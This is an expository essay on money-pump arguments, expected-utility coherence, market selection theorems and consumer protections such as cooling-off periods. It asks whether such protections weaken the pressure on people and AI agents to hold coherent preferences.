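# Consumer protection as a substitute for coherent preferences, in people and in AI agents

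## Incoherent preferences and the argument that exploitation removes them

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit together well enough for an observer to describe its choices as maximising expected utility. A choice's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An agent can be a person, a company, or an AI system that searches, negotiates and pays on someone's behalf. People are often incoherent, and economists can easily get volunteers to contradict their own preferences in the laboratory. In theory, a person with contradictory preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each looked attractive at the time.

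Few people lose everything this way. One reason is consumer protection, the laws and market practices that prevent, cancel or refund many bad purchases. Some AI researchers have argued that exploitation will push capable AI systems toward coherence, because incoherent systems will keep losing resources. Exploitation means taking resources from an agent through trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. The argument is strongest when the agent that made the bad trades bears the losses, but consumer protection shifts many of them to others.

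### A worked money pump

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a job negotiation in 1955. A university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The candidate prefers A to B, and B to C, because each time the extra prestige is worth a slightly lower salary. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean, who knows this, charges the candidate $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract again but has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the trades.

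This is a money pump: a series of trades, each accepted willingly, that leaves an agent with what it started with and less money.

The simple version fails against a candidate who knows all three offers in advance, because such a candidate can reason backwards. A candidate who holds B at the third offer will pay to get A, so accepting the second swap means ending up with A and $60 less. Refusing the second swap means keeping C, which the candidate likes better. The candidate therefore pays only for C and refuses the second swap.

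Gustafsson answers with a money pump that exploits agents who think ahead. The candidate holds A, and the dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for a small fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, then C if the candidate refuses that too. A candidate who thinks ahead expects to take C over A at the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with a fee. The candidate prefers A to B by more than the fee, and so pays to keep A, even though refusing all three offers would have kept it for free. But this works only if the dean has an accurate picture of the candidate's preferences and controls the contracts, and the candidate believes that the offers will come in that order.

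### The axioms of expected utility

Circular preferences break one of the rules, or axioms, of expected utility theory. Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy the following four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
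- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to the same lottery with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when that chance is low enough.

Independence is the least obvious of these, and people violate it regularly. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article on the online reference site Arbital. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. With u for utility and u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). The second requires 0.5 × u($1 million) < 0.45 × u($5 million), and doubling both sides gives u($1 million) < 0.9 ×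 u($5 million), so no utility function satisfies both.

An exploiter can profit from this contradiction by offering the player a gamble on a fair coin. The player wins nothing if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player gets the prize selected by a switch, which can be set to a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at the certain $1 million, so before the toss the player has a 50% chance of $1 million. The player prefers a 45% chance of $5 million and pays a penny to flip the switch. If the coin then lands tails, the player prefers the certain $1 million and pays a second penny to flip the switch back.

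### From money pumps to advanced AI

In a March 2008 talk, Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009). He described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, so it wastes time and energy travelling in circles. Adversaries have an incentive to look for such faults and take money from whoever has them. He argued that in an economy this incentive pushes agents toward rational behaviour, much as natural selection does with competing species.

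Omohundro also noted that markets and evolution create pressure to fix only the faults that competitors are currently exploiting, so an agent can keep a fault that nobody has found. He expected a self-improving AI to examine its own design, consider every possible vulnerability, including those no one had yet exploited, and remove the ones that would not take too many resources to fix.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument depends less on adversaries. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he describes an agent that pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley. It has spent $150 to end up where it started, though nobody was trying to exploit it. The agent may notice the waste and change, or its programmers may notice and decide that they do not want their AI spending money on circular taxi rides. Neither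 needs to know any decision theory to see that the money is gone. Yudkowsky concluded that people should not expect to predict any large incoherence in a highly optimised agent, because the agent can also spot and remove whatever a human can easily spot.

He allowed for exceptions. Perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent can perform, and an incoherence that does the agent no damage would not be worth even a little computing power to fix.

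### How much there is to exploit

Recent measurements differ on how incoherent language models' preferences are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports tests in which seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, chose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The researchers fitted a single utility ranking to each model in each domain. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices that weren't used to fit them, and the models passed checks for transitivity.

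*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a stricter test. Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. If its choices come from one set of scores plus random noise, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. Every combination of model and dataset in the study broke this rule more than noise could explain. Both results can be true, because the two studies' questions were about different things, and because one ranking can account for the great majority of a model's choices while the exceptions, which an exploiter would have to find, follow a pattern of their own.

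Incoherent beliefs can be exploited in a similar way, and the maximum loss can be calculated. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose current forecast differs from the average of the forecasts they expect to make after seeing new data. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that these two forecasts give to any event. A bettor who offers contracts that the model considers fair can guarantee a win of at most D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth. If a model gives rain a 60% chance now but expects its forecast tomorrow to average 40%, D is 0.2 and the model can lose a sixth of its wealth. This is the worst case, in which a bettor works against the model. When the same researchers had models choose which data to collect, a task with no adversary, the harm from inconsistent choices depended mainly on how accurate the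 models' predictions were.

### Objections to the argument

In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales divided the argument that advanced AI will be coherent into three premises. The first, Exploitability, is that an agent violating any of the four axioms is open to a guaranteed loss. The second, Avoidance, is that advanced AI will not be open to such losses. The third, Informativeness, is that knowing an AI acts as if maximising expected utility lets people make useful predictions about it. Bales rejected all three, though he thought weaker versions might survive.

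The argument from exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of a terrible outcome. That may be strange, but the agent gets a lower risk in return. Gustafsson concedes this gap. Completeness is also disputed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Petersen's 2023 choice rule, which keeps agents with incomplete preferences safe from money pumps.

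The premise that an AI has coherent preferences is uninformative on its own, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Suppose an agent pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but it may value a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two, in which case it got what it wanted each time. The premise becomes useful only once people know something about what the AI values.

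Avoidance is the premise that matters most for consumer protection. The argument for it is that developers and AI systems themselves will work hard to make AI competent, partly because of competition, and that being exploitable makes AI less competent. Bales pointed out that some successful organisations have this fault. On a company board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Each director is consistent, but the board as a whole votes for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Companies face harsh competition and many still decide by majority vote, so either the fault does them little harm or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

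Bales argued that an agent with circular preferences loses money to exploitation only if it actually meets someone who knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the means to do so. If the preferences are about a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter has to have some of it.

Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. The work of making an AI's preferences consistent could instead go into making it better at, say, finance. Deciding by expected utility over a detailed picture of the world takes more computation than any system has. And an AI with circular preferences may prefer not to create a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, even though its designer prefers C. Bales concluded that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh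 its benefits. He did not rule out a weaker claim, that AI will move closer to coherence mainly in situations that it often meets and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had reached a similar view about a decade earlier by looking at people, whose preferences are incoherent but who mostly are not ruined as a result. They buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they seldom lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An AI that could limit its losses to that level would be under only weak pressure to become coherent. A perfect maximiser of expected utility would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that is not yet one has no reason to treat them that way. It might also consider becoming one dangerous, because anything it left out of its new utility function could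 be lost for good. Armstrong thought that the pressure would be strongest in highly competitive settings, where others exploit the weaknesses they find.

Armstrong also cited people who turn down high-powered careers, but this is weak evidence because someone who values free time can do that with coherent preferences. His observation that people's losses stay small is better evidence, but it doesn't show why they stay small. Armstrong's explanation was that people are fairly good at avoiding exploitation. It could equally be that other people stop the exploiters or make them give the money back.

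### When the risk of loss changes an agent

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists four conditions that have to hold before a possible loss makes an agent more coherent. First, the agent has to be able to detect its incoherence, which is hard when the problem lies in the relations among many preferences. Second, the realistic chance of loss has to be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. Third, the prospect of loss has to move the agent toward coherence. It could instead conclude that losing the money was fine because every single trade was good. Fourth, the agent has to be able to change its own preferences.

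Similar conditions apply when someone else, such as the agent's creator, can change it. Grace doubted that coherence would be a separate motive for creators, because they already want an agent whose preferences match their own. She called the overall effect "coherence pressure" and thought it might often be too weak to matter. Below, "pressure toward coherence" has a slightly broader meaning: any process that makes less coherent agents lose resources, change or be replaced.

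### Incoherence, ignorance and weak bargaining power

The dean in Gustafsson's story exploits only the structure of the candidate's preferences. The candidate has read the contracts and knows what each is worth. Bales noted that most people who lose money to others lose it in different ways: fraudsters give them false information, investors understand the market better than they do, and employers have economic power over them.

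People with perfectly coherent preferences can still be exploited through their ignorance. Gustafsson requires a proper money pump to work on an agent that knows the whole set-up, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. *Unfair Terms* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its case law, includes a dispute over a loan from a Hungarian bank that was denominated in Swiss francs but repaid in Hungarian forints at the current exchange rate. The rate moved against the two borrowers and their monthly payments rose sharply. Borrowers with consistent preferences could still have been unaware of the currency risk, and the courts had to decide whether the bank had set it out in plain, intelligible language.

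A seller can exploit a customer's weak bargaining power even when the customer is well informed and has coherent preferences. In another case in the summary, a German consumer association challenged a standard contract term that let the gas supplier RWE change its prices unilaterally. The association acted for 25 customers and tried to recover €16,128.63 that they had paid after four price increases between 2003 and 2005. A customer could have read and understood the term and still been unable to change it.

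Coherence guards only against the dean's kind of exploitation. Consumer protection covers more, and its official justifications start from the other two problems. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, EU law on unfair terms is based on the idea that consumers have less bargaining power and knowledge than sellers. UNCTAD's *United Nations Guidelines for Consumer Protection* (2016) refer to imbalances in economic terms, education and bargaining power, and call for action against misleading claims and one-sided standard contracts. Incoherent buyers benefit from remedies that require no explanation. A cooling-off period, for example, lets a buyer cancel within a set time after a purchase without giving a reason. This helps buyers who were deceived or pressured, as well as those whose preferences have simply reversed since the purchase.

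Suppose a protective institution (a law, rule or organisation that prevents, cancels or refunds losses from exploitation) returns the candidate's $60. The candidate's preferences are still circular, but the chance of loss that Grace lists as a requirement is gone. The incoherence now resembles Yudkowsky's exception, a fault that does the agent no damage and is not worth fixing. Someone still has to pay for the refund, whether the dean, the university or an insurer. This leaves open whether the pressure toward coherence disappears when an institution absorbs the loss or passes to whoever pays.

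## How absorbing losses changes which agents survive in a market

Refunds can remove the pressure toward coherence or just move it elsewhere, depending on who pays for them. In a simple model with invented numbers, two groups start with equal wealth and earn the same return on it. The coherent group loses nothing to exploitation, while the other loses 2% of its wealth a year. Because their returns are equal, the exploited group's wealth relative to the coherent group's shrinks by 2% a year and halves in about 35 years.

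If a protective institution refunds 90% of the losses, the retained loss, which is the part that stays with the exploited agent after cancellations and refunds, falls to 0.2% of wealth a year. The agent's relative wealth then takes about 350 years to halve. If an agent loses a share x of its wealth each year and gets back a share s of that loss, its relative wealth halves in about ln 2 / ((1 − s)x) years, where ln 2 is about 0.69. After 350 years, the exploited group would have half of the other group's wealth with refunds and about a thousandth without them.

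Other differences between people easily outweigh a retained loss of 0.2%. The exploited group could keep pace by saving an extra 0.2% of its wealth each year. The model also assumes the exploiters belong to neither group. If the coherent group does the exploiting, it gains what the other group loses, and without refunds the halving takes only about 20 years.

### Who pays for the refunds

In the first year, the refunds equal 1.8% of the exploited group's wealth. If everyone funds them through a levy in proportion to wealth, the levy is 0.9%. The coherent group then loses 0.9%, and the exploited group loses 1.1%, which is the levy plus the 0.2% that isn't refunded. Both groups are poorer than they would be without exploitation, but the gap between them is still 0.2 percentage points. If each group instead pays a premium matched to its own losses, the exploited group pays 1.8% to get 1.8% back,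 and the gap returns to 2 percentage points.

| Who pays for the refunds | Coherent group's loss in year one | Exploited group's loss in year one | Time for relative wealth to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no refunds) | 0% | 2% | 35 years |
| The exploiters | 0% | 0.2% | 350 years |
| Everyone, through an even levy | 0.9% | 1.1% | 350 years |
| Half through the levy, half through matched premiums | 0.45% | 1.55% | 63 years |
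| Each group, through matched premiums | 0% | 2% | 35 years |

An even levy is hard to sustain in a competitive insurance market. An insurer that can tell the groups apart can offer the coherent group a lower price, which leaves its rivals with customers who cost more to cover. The levy lasts only if the coherent group cannot opt out or insurers cannot tell the groups apart.

Matched premiums might even strengthen the pressure toward coherence. Katja Grace's first condition for a loss to make an agent more coherent was that the agent must be able to detect its incoherence. A person who loses a little money in dozens of separate trades may never connect them, but a premium of 1.8% is a single bill, and it falls if the person stops making the trades. The same applies to an AI agent, whether the bill goes to its user, the firm that deployed it or the firm that trained it.

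### The market selection theorems

Since the 1950s, economists have studied how losses drive agents out of markets, mostly in settings without refunds. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces this work to a debate about firms. Critics of standard theory objected that managers lacked the information and tools to maximise profits. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that firms which fail to maximise profits lose resources and can continue "only by the addition of resources from the outside". A refund paid for by other people is one such addition.

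Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) proved versions of this idea for financial markets. Their traders are coherent, but some hold mistaken beliefs about how likely events are. Markets are complete, meaning that for every possible event, traders can buy a security that pays out only if that event happens. The economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. If all traders have the same discount factor, the weight they put on next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, only those with the most accurate beliefs survive. Everyone else's consumption approaches zero over time.

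For example, suppose two traders bet repeatedly on a fair coin. The first correctly believes the chance of heads is 50%, and the second believes it is 60%. Both have logarithmic utility, so doubling their consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction. After each toss, the second trader's consumption relative to the first's is multiplied by the probability the second gave to the result, divided by the probability the first gave it. Heads multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One of each multiplies it by 0.96, a loss of about 2% per toss, so the second trader's relative consumption halves roughly every 34 tosses. This is almost the same speed as in the model without refunds. More cautious traders place smaller bets, which slows the process but doesn't change the outcome.

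Patience can make up for inaccuracy. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints*, give each trader i a survival index:

ln βᵢ − Σ π(w) ln [π(w)/πᵢ(w)]

Here βᵢ is the trader's discount factor, π(w) is the true probability of event w, and πᵢ(w) is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum runs over the events the trader can trade on. It is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. If two traders have access to the same assets, the one with the strictly lower index vanishes with probability one.

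In the coin example, the sum is about 0.0204 for the trader who believes in 60% heads. That trader would still outlast the accurate one if their discount factor were 0.98 and the accurate trader's were 0.96, because a more patient trader saves more.

### Limits on what people may trade

Many investors can't buy every asset. Some funds may hold only highly rated bonds, and about half of American households own no shares. Guerdjikova and Quiggin asked which traders survive when they face different limits such as these. A limited trader cannot make trades that distinguish between some events. Someone who can insure only against losing their own job, for example, cannot bet on whether a neighbour will lose theirs.

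Being limited to fewer assets does not by itself ruin a trader. Suppose each trader can trade every asset that more limited traders can. If all are equally patient and have correct beliefs about the events they can trade on, they all survive, though the more limited ones may be worse off.

When beliefs or patience differ, the exact condition is as follows. Let trader i be more limited than trader j, and let Wᵢ be the set of events that i can trade on. Trader i can survive only if

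ln βᵢ − Σ π(w) ln [π(w)/πᵢ(w)] ≥ ln βⱼ − Σ π(w) ln [π(w)/πⱼ(w)],

where both sums run over Wᵢ. If i's index is strictly lower, i vanishes with probability one. The condition ignores whatever i believes about events outside Wᵢ. A person who is sure that a fair coin favours heads loses nothing by it if the law forbids them to bet on coins. Someone who can buy only bonds needs no beliefs about particular events at all, and survives if they are as patient as everyone else.

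The less limited trader can survive with a lower index than the more limited one. In Guerdjikova and Quiggin's example, Ann and Bob each earn 2 when employed and 1 when unemployed. Bob can buy a bond and insurance against losing his own job, while Ann can trade on every combination of who is employed and who isn't. When Bob is unemployed, the economy's total income is 3 if Ann has a job and 2 if she doesn't. Bob must consume the same amount in both cases, so he can't consume all the income in both, and Ann gets what is left. If the two are equally patient and agree on how likely Bob is to lose his job, Ann survives even if she badly misjudges the chance that they are both unemployed.

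The result for two traders requires this kind of difference in total income to persist over time. With more than two traders, the two least limited survive under similar conditions, but whether the others survive also depends on the accuracy of the traders' beliefs about finer distinctions.

Removing a limit on what a trader can buy and sell can ruin the person it protected. When a trader gains access to new assets, their beliefs about the events those assets depend on start to affect whether they survive. If the other traders are equally patient and share the same beliefs, the newcomer vanishes from the market with probability one unless their beliefs are at least as close to the truth as everyone else's. If the others' beliefs are correct, a newcomer who has to guess the probabilities, or learn them from experience, will vanish.

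Guerdjikova and Quiggin give the practical example of an employer that replaces a pension of a guaranteed amount with a fund that employees invest themselves. The employees have more opportunities to share risk, and they expect to gain. But they can now lose money by misjudging assets they never had to think about before.

These results describe what happens over an infinite time horizon, and an agent can take far longer than a human lifetime to vanish from the market. They also assume that all trading takes place at the start. When people trade repeatedly, survival depends on how limits, beliefs and patience interact, and no simple index determines it.

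Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, studied repeated trading in markets with fewer securities than events. In such markets, many different beliefs lead a trader to buy the same things. If one of those beliefs lets a trader survive, so do the others, even badly mistaken ones. Coury and Sciubba also constructed economies in which an impatient trader with wrong beliefs survives alongside a more patient, accurate one and affects prices. Other economists have found cases where a trader with correct beliefs does not survive.

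### Whether trading limits leave people better off

Some limits improve people's welfare even when nobody is at risk of ruin. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two people and two possible events. The first person believes the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the second believes the reverse. They have one unit of goods to share whichever event happens, and both have logarithmic utility. In a free market they bet, and each ends up with 0.6 units if the event they consider likelier happens and 0.4 if it doesn't. Each considers the bet worth about 2% more consumption than an even split.

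They cannot both be right. If each event has a true probability of 0.5, the bet hurts each of them as much as losing about 2% of consumption, and a ban on betting would help both. Because they are equally wrong, neither would drive the other out of the market if they bet repeatedly. Both want to bet only because they disagree about the facts. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

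A ban helps both people only if the true probability p of the first event is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The first person is better off with an even split than with the bet if p ln 1.2 + (1 − p) ln 0.8 is less than zero, which holds when p is below about 0.55. By symmetry, the second person is better off with an even split when p is above about 0.45. Outside that range, a ban takes away one person's gain from betting. At p = 0.6 the first person is right, and in repeated bets the second person's consumption relative to the first's would halve about every nine rounds.

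Regulators rarely know the true probabilities either, so Blume and colleagues simulated markets under many combinations of beliefs and judged each market by how its worst-off trader fared. In one simulation, a trader put a 55% chance on an event with a true chance of 50%. With complete markets, the trader's consumption fell on average from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100 periods, and their wealth fell by about three years' income. The trader attributed these losses to bad luck and still expected to prosper. The overall harm was equivalent to a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption.

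The researchers then varied both traders' beliefs between 45% and 55% while keeping the true probability at 50%. In the worst case, the worst-off trader lost the equivalent of about 7% of consumption in complete markets and about half a percent in a market that offered only bonds.

A tax on transactions slows the rate at which a mistaken trader loses wealth, much as a refund does in the model, but the trader may still vanish eventually. A limit on borrowing instead caps the total the trader can lose.

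### Competition as a form of protection

Competition between sellers can protect people without any ban or refund. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives the example of a person who believes that eating an apple will save their life. They would pay $10 million for one, but they pay the ordinary price because apple sellers compete. But if they believe only one farm's apples work, that farmer can charge a fortune.

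Similar reasoning applies to preferences that change over time. In Laibson's main example, a person will receive 3 units of goods on day one, 2 on day two and 1 on day three. On any day, the person gives full weight to that day's satisfaction and half weight to each later day's. On day one they therefore weigh days two and three equally, but on day two they will care twice as much about day two as about day three. The person doesn't foresee this change.

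A single trader who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers can profit from it. The trader first offers a more even split of goods between days two and three, in return for a small part of the total. On day two the person wants to shift goods back to that day, and the trader charges for this too.

| Goods on days one, two and three | One trader makes all the offers | Traders compete |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
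| After the trade on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader keeps about a third of a unit, and the person ends up with less on every day than they started with. This is a Dutch book, a sequence of trades that leaves a consumer with strictly less than they had at the start. When traders compete, they undercut one another until the person can change their mind and change it back without losing anything.

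Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that no consumer falls for a Dutch book in a competitive economy. The theorem holds however wrong people are about their own future behaviour, but it requires preferences to be separable over time, meaning that a person's enjoyment of one day's consumption doesn't depend on what they consume on other days.

The theorem weakens the argument that exploitation removes incoherence, because the dean in Gustafsson's money pump profits only if no one else offers contracts. If several deans competed to swap contracts, the $20 fees would fall toward the cost of the paperwork. But competition removes only the exploiter's profit, so Yudkowsky's agent that travels in a circle by taxi would still have to pay for the fuel and the drivers' time.

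People can also make themselves worse off in a competitive market without losing any wealth. Laibson considers the same person starting with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units on days one, two and three. After trading at competitive prices, they end up with 3, 2 and 1. By the preferences the person holds on each of the three days, this is worse than not trading. It isn't a Dutch book, because day one gains what day three loses. The total is still 6 units and no trader made a profit, so the harm doesn't reduce the person's relative wealth.

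### When competition fails to protect

In *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets* (2012), Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka criticised what they called the "safety-in-markets" argument, that firms compete so hard for customers whose mistakes are profitable to them that they hand the profits back through better deals. They objected to the conclusion that competition is enough to protect consumers who misjudge their own behaviour. That conclusion is broader than Laibson and Yariv's theorem, which concerns only Dutch books, so their criticism doesn't contradict the theorem.

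In the first model, a borrower chooses a loan contract and later repays over two periods. When the first repayment is due, the borrower cares less about the second than they did when signing. A borrower who foresees this will choose a contract that commits them to a sensible schedule, but one who even slightly overestimates their self-control instead gets a contract with an attractive option to repay early and a costlier option to delay.

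Suppose that repaying an amount x causes the borrower x²/2 of discomfort, and that when the first payment is due they count later discomfort at half its value. A borrower who foresees this borrows 2 and repays 1 in each period. A borrower who doesn't foresee it borrows 3, expecting to repay 1.73 in the first period and nothing after that, but ends up repaying 1 and then 2. The benefit of the loan minus the discomfort of repaying it is 1 for the first borrower and 0.5 for the second.

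A tiny misjudgement is enough because the lender designs the loan so that, when the first repayment is due, the borrower finds paying early and delaying equally unpleasant. Anyone with slightly more self-control would pay early, so a borrower who overestimates their self-control at all expects to do so. The lender would lose money if the borrower paid early, but knows that they won't.

Heidhues and colleagues proposed a ban on large penalties for small delays in repayment, which they compared to American rules on subprime mortgages and credit cards. Lenders would instead have to charge interest on whatever amount the borrower postpones, so a small misjudgement would cost the borrower little.

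The lender in this model lends 3 and receives 3, so it breaks even. The borrower is worse off, but no wealth has passed to anyone else. In their second model, firms can keep the money. Suppose a bank account costs €100 to run and brings in €300 in fees that naive customers fail to notice. Full competition would drive the price of opening an account down to minus €200, so banks would be paying customers to join. But some people would take the €200 and never use the account. If this takes no effort and fewer than a third of potential customers are naive, no bank will set a price below zero. Each bank then keeps €200 per naive customer, however many banks compete.

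Heidhues and colleagues thought this happens in retail banking. German banks earned about €2,560 a year per customer from securities transactions. Even if each account cost €1,500 to run, banks under full competition would pay each new customer more than €1,000.

This also affects who pays for consumer protection. In the example, a law that cuts the hidden fees by €50 saves naive customers the full €50, although firms often argue that they will pass the cost of a rule on to customers. The banks still have no reason to charge more than zero up front, because they are still competing for customers.

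When banks can offer low opening prices, hidden fees may subsidise more careful customers. Suppose an account costs €100 to run and has €60 in hidden fees, which half of the customers pay and the other half avoid with a little effort. Competition pushes the opening price down to €70, so naive customers pay €130 in total and careful ones pay €70. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, conclude that competition often redistributes money from naive to sophisticated consumers in this way. An even levy has the opposite effect, because it makes careful people pay part of the cost of others' mistakes.

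A bank with honest prices would have to charge €100, so it could not easily win these customers over. Careful customers already pay €70, and naive customers who learn about the fees do better by staying and avoiding them. Laibson calls this the "curse of education" because teaching customers about their mistakes makes them unprofitable. The €60 gap gives customers a reason to become more careful, but banks have no incentive to help them.

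### From mistaken beliefs to incoherent preferences

The market selection theorems concern coherent agents with mistaken beliefs. Blume and Easley described this restriction as "unfortunate", because decision theorists had developed many other plausible models of choice. The proofs require a utility function, which an agent with circular preferences doesn't have. The survival index also can't be calculated for an agent whose probabilities contradict each other, because it has no single set of beliefs to use.

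The reasoning about relative wealth still applies. An agent that is left with larger losses than others, and doesn't make up for them with higher returns or savings, falls behind whatever the cause. Incoherence is only one possible cause, and it may be a minor one. For example, an agent's forecast for a fair coin might swing between 45% and 55% heads for no reason. If it bets once per toss against an accurate trader, under the same assumptions as before, its relative consumption halves about every 138 tosses. The coherent agent that always believes in 60% heads falls behind four times as fast.

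The inconsistent agent does worse if someone can trade with it twice on the same toss. A single trader could sell it a $1 bet on heads for 55 cents when its forecast is high and buy the bet back for 45 cents when its forecast is low. In a competitive market, the agent could make both trades at close to 50 cents and lose almost nothing by changing its mind.

Coherence doesn't guarantee survival either. Coury and Sciubba describe an earlier model by Blume and Easley in which all traders save at the same rate. Traders with accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility accumulate wealth fastest. Coherent traders with accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk can vanish, while irrational traders can survive if they happen to invest similarly to the logarithmic ones. Dutta and Radner found in 1999 that firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time,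 while firms that follow other rules have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

Guerdjikova and Quiggin's findings about limits have a rough counterpart for incoherent agents. If a rule prevents anyone from offering the last swap in a money pump, an agent with circular preferences cannot complete the circle, so it loses no money from that fault. The agent may keep the fault for years, and if the rule is later repealed, it can start losing money at once, like the employee who has to invest a pension for the first time.

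## Cooling-off periods and rights to cancel

A rule that forbids a trade also stops people who would have been glad they made it. A cooling-off period lets the trade happen and gives the buyer a set time to undo it. Britain introduced one in 1964 for goods bought on instalments, and Michigan followed in 1965. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) recounts that supporters of the early American laws worried most about door-to-door salespeople whom customers could not easily get out of the house. One company's script for selling a camera gave the price as $9.97 a year. Near the end, the salesperson asked for $9.97 a month instead, so that 15 years of instalments fell due in 15 months.

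### From sale to refund

Since 1974 a rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has let buyers cancel many sales made away from the seller's premises. It works as follows:

1. The seller makes the sale at the buyer's home, or at a temporary location such as a hotel room, and hands over a contract with a notice of the right to cancel and a cancellation form.
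2. The buyer has until midnight on the third business day to send the form back, and need not give a reason.
3. The seller has ten business days to refund the money.
4. The buyer makes any delivered goods available for collection. A seller who doesn't collect them within 20 days loses them.

When the FTC reviewed its cooling-off rule in 2009, the only business that objected was a seller of fresh fish, which complained that customers could cancel and keep the fish for free.

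The rule does not cover purchases made entirely online, by post or by phone. It also excludes sales below $25 at home or $130 elsewhere, emergency repairs, real estate, insurance and securities. There is no general right to cancel a contract within three days, though many Americans believe there is. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* gives the example of Sundance Vacations, which sold lodging packages under contracts stating that customers could not cancel.

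The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from doorstep sales and most purchases made at a distance, including online. The buyer then has another 14 days to send the goods back and usually pays the postage. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but may wait until the buyer has sent the goods back. If the seller never told the buyer about the right to withdraw, the buyer gets up to 12 extra months. The exclusions include custom-made and perishable goods, unsealed software and hygiene products, hotel bookings and event tickets for fixed dates, and downloads that have begun with the buyer's consent.

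For goods, the European period starts on delivery, while the American one starts at the sale. American sellers often hold goods back until the buyer can no longer cancel. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, about 82% of buyers said their order arrived after the three days were over, so they had time to reconsider the price but could not inspect the goods before the deadline.

Another EU directive, adopted in 2023, requires businesses that sell through websites or apps to offer an online withdrawal function from 19 June 2026. The buyer identifies the contract, confirms the withdrawal on screen and receives an acknowledgement.

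Cancelling a subscription usually stops future payments but, unlike cancelling during a cooling-off period, doesn't undo the original purchase. In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, but an older statute still requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

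### Why this comes close to replacing coherence

Most consumer protections apply only when the seller has done something wrong, but a right to cancel lets buyers undo a purchase because they no longer want it. They can then act on a later preference over an earlier one at little cost. In Yudkowsky's coin example, the player pays a penny to flip a switch before the toss and another penny to flip it back afterwards. A player who could cancel the first flip would return the switch to its original setting and recover the first penny, without making the two preferences consistent.

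The right to cancel works less well against circular preferences. Gustafsson's job candidate pays $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the original contract. Cancelling only the last swap would leave the candidate with a contract they like less, so they have no reason to do it. They would recover the $60 only by considering the three swaps together and cancelling them all. A cooling-off period can substitute for consistency over time, but an agent that judges each trade separately may never use it to escape a money pump.

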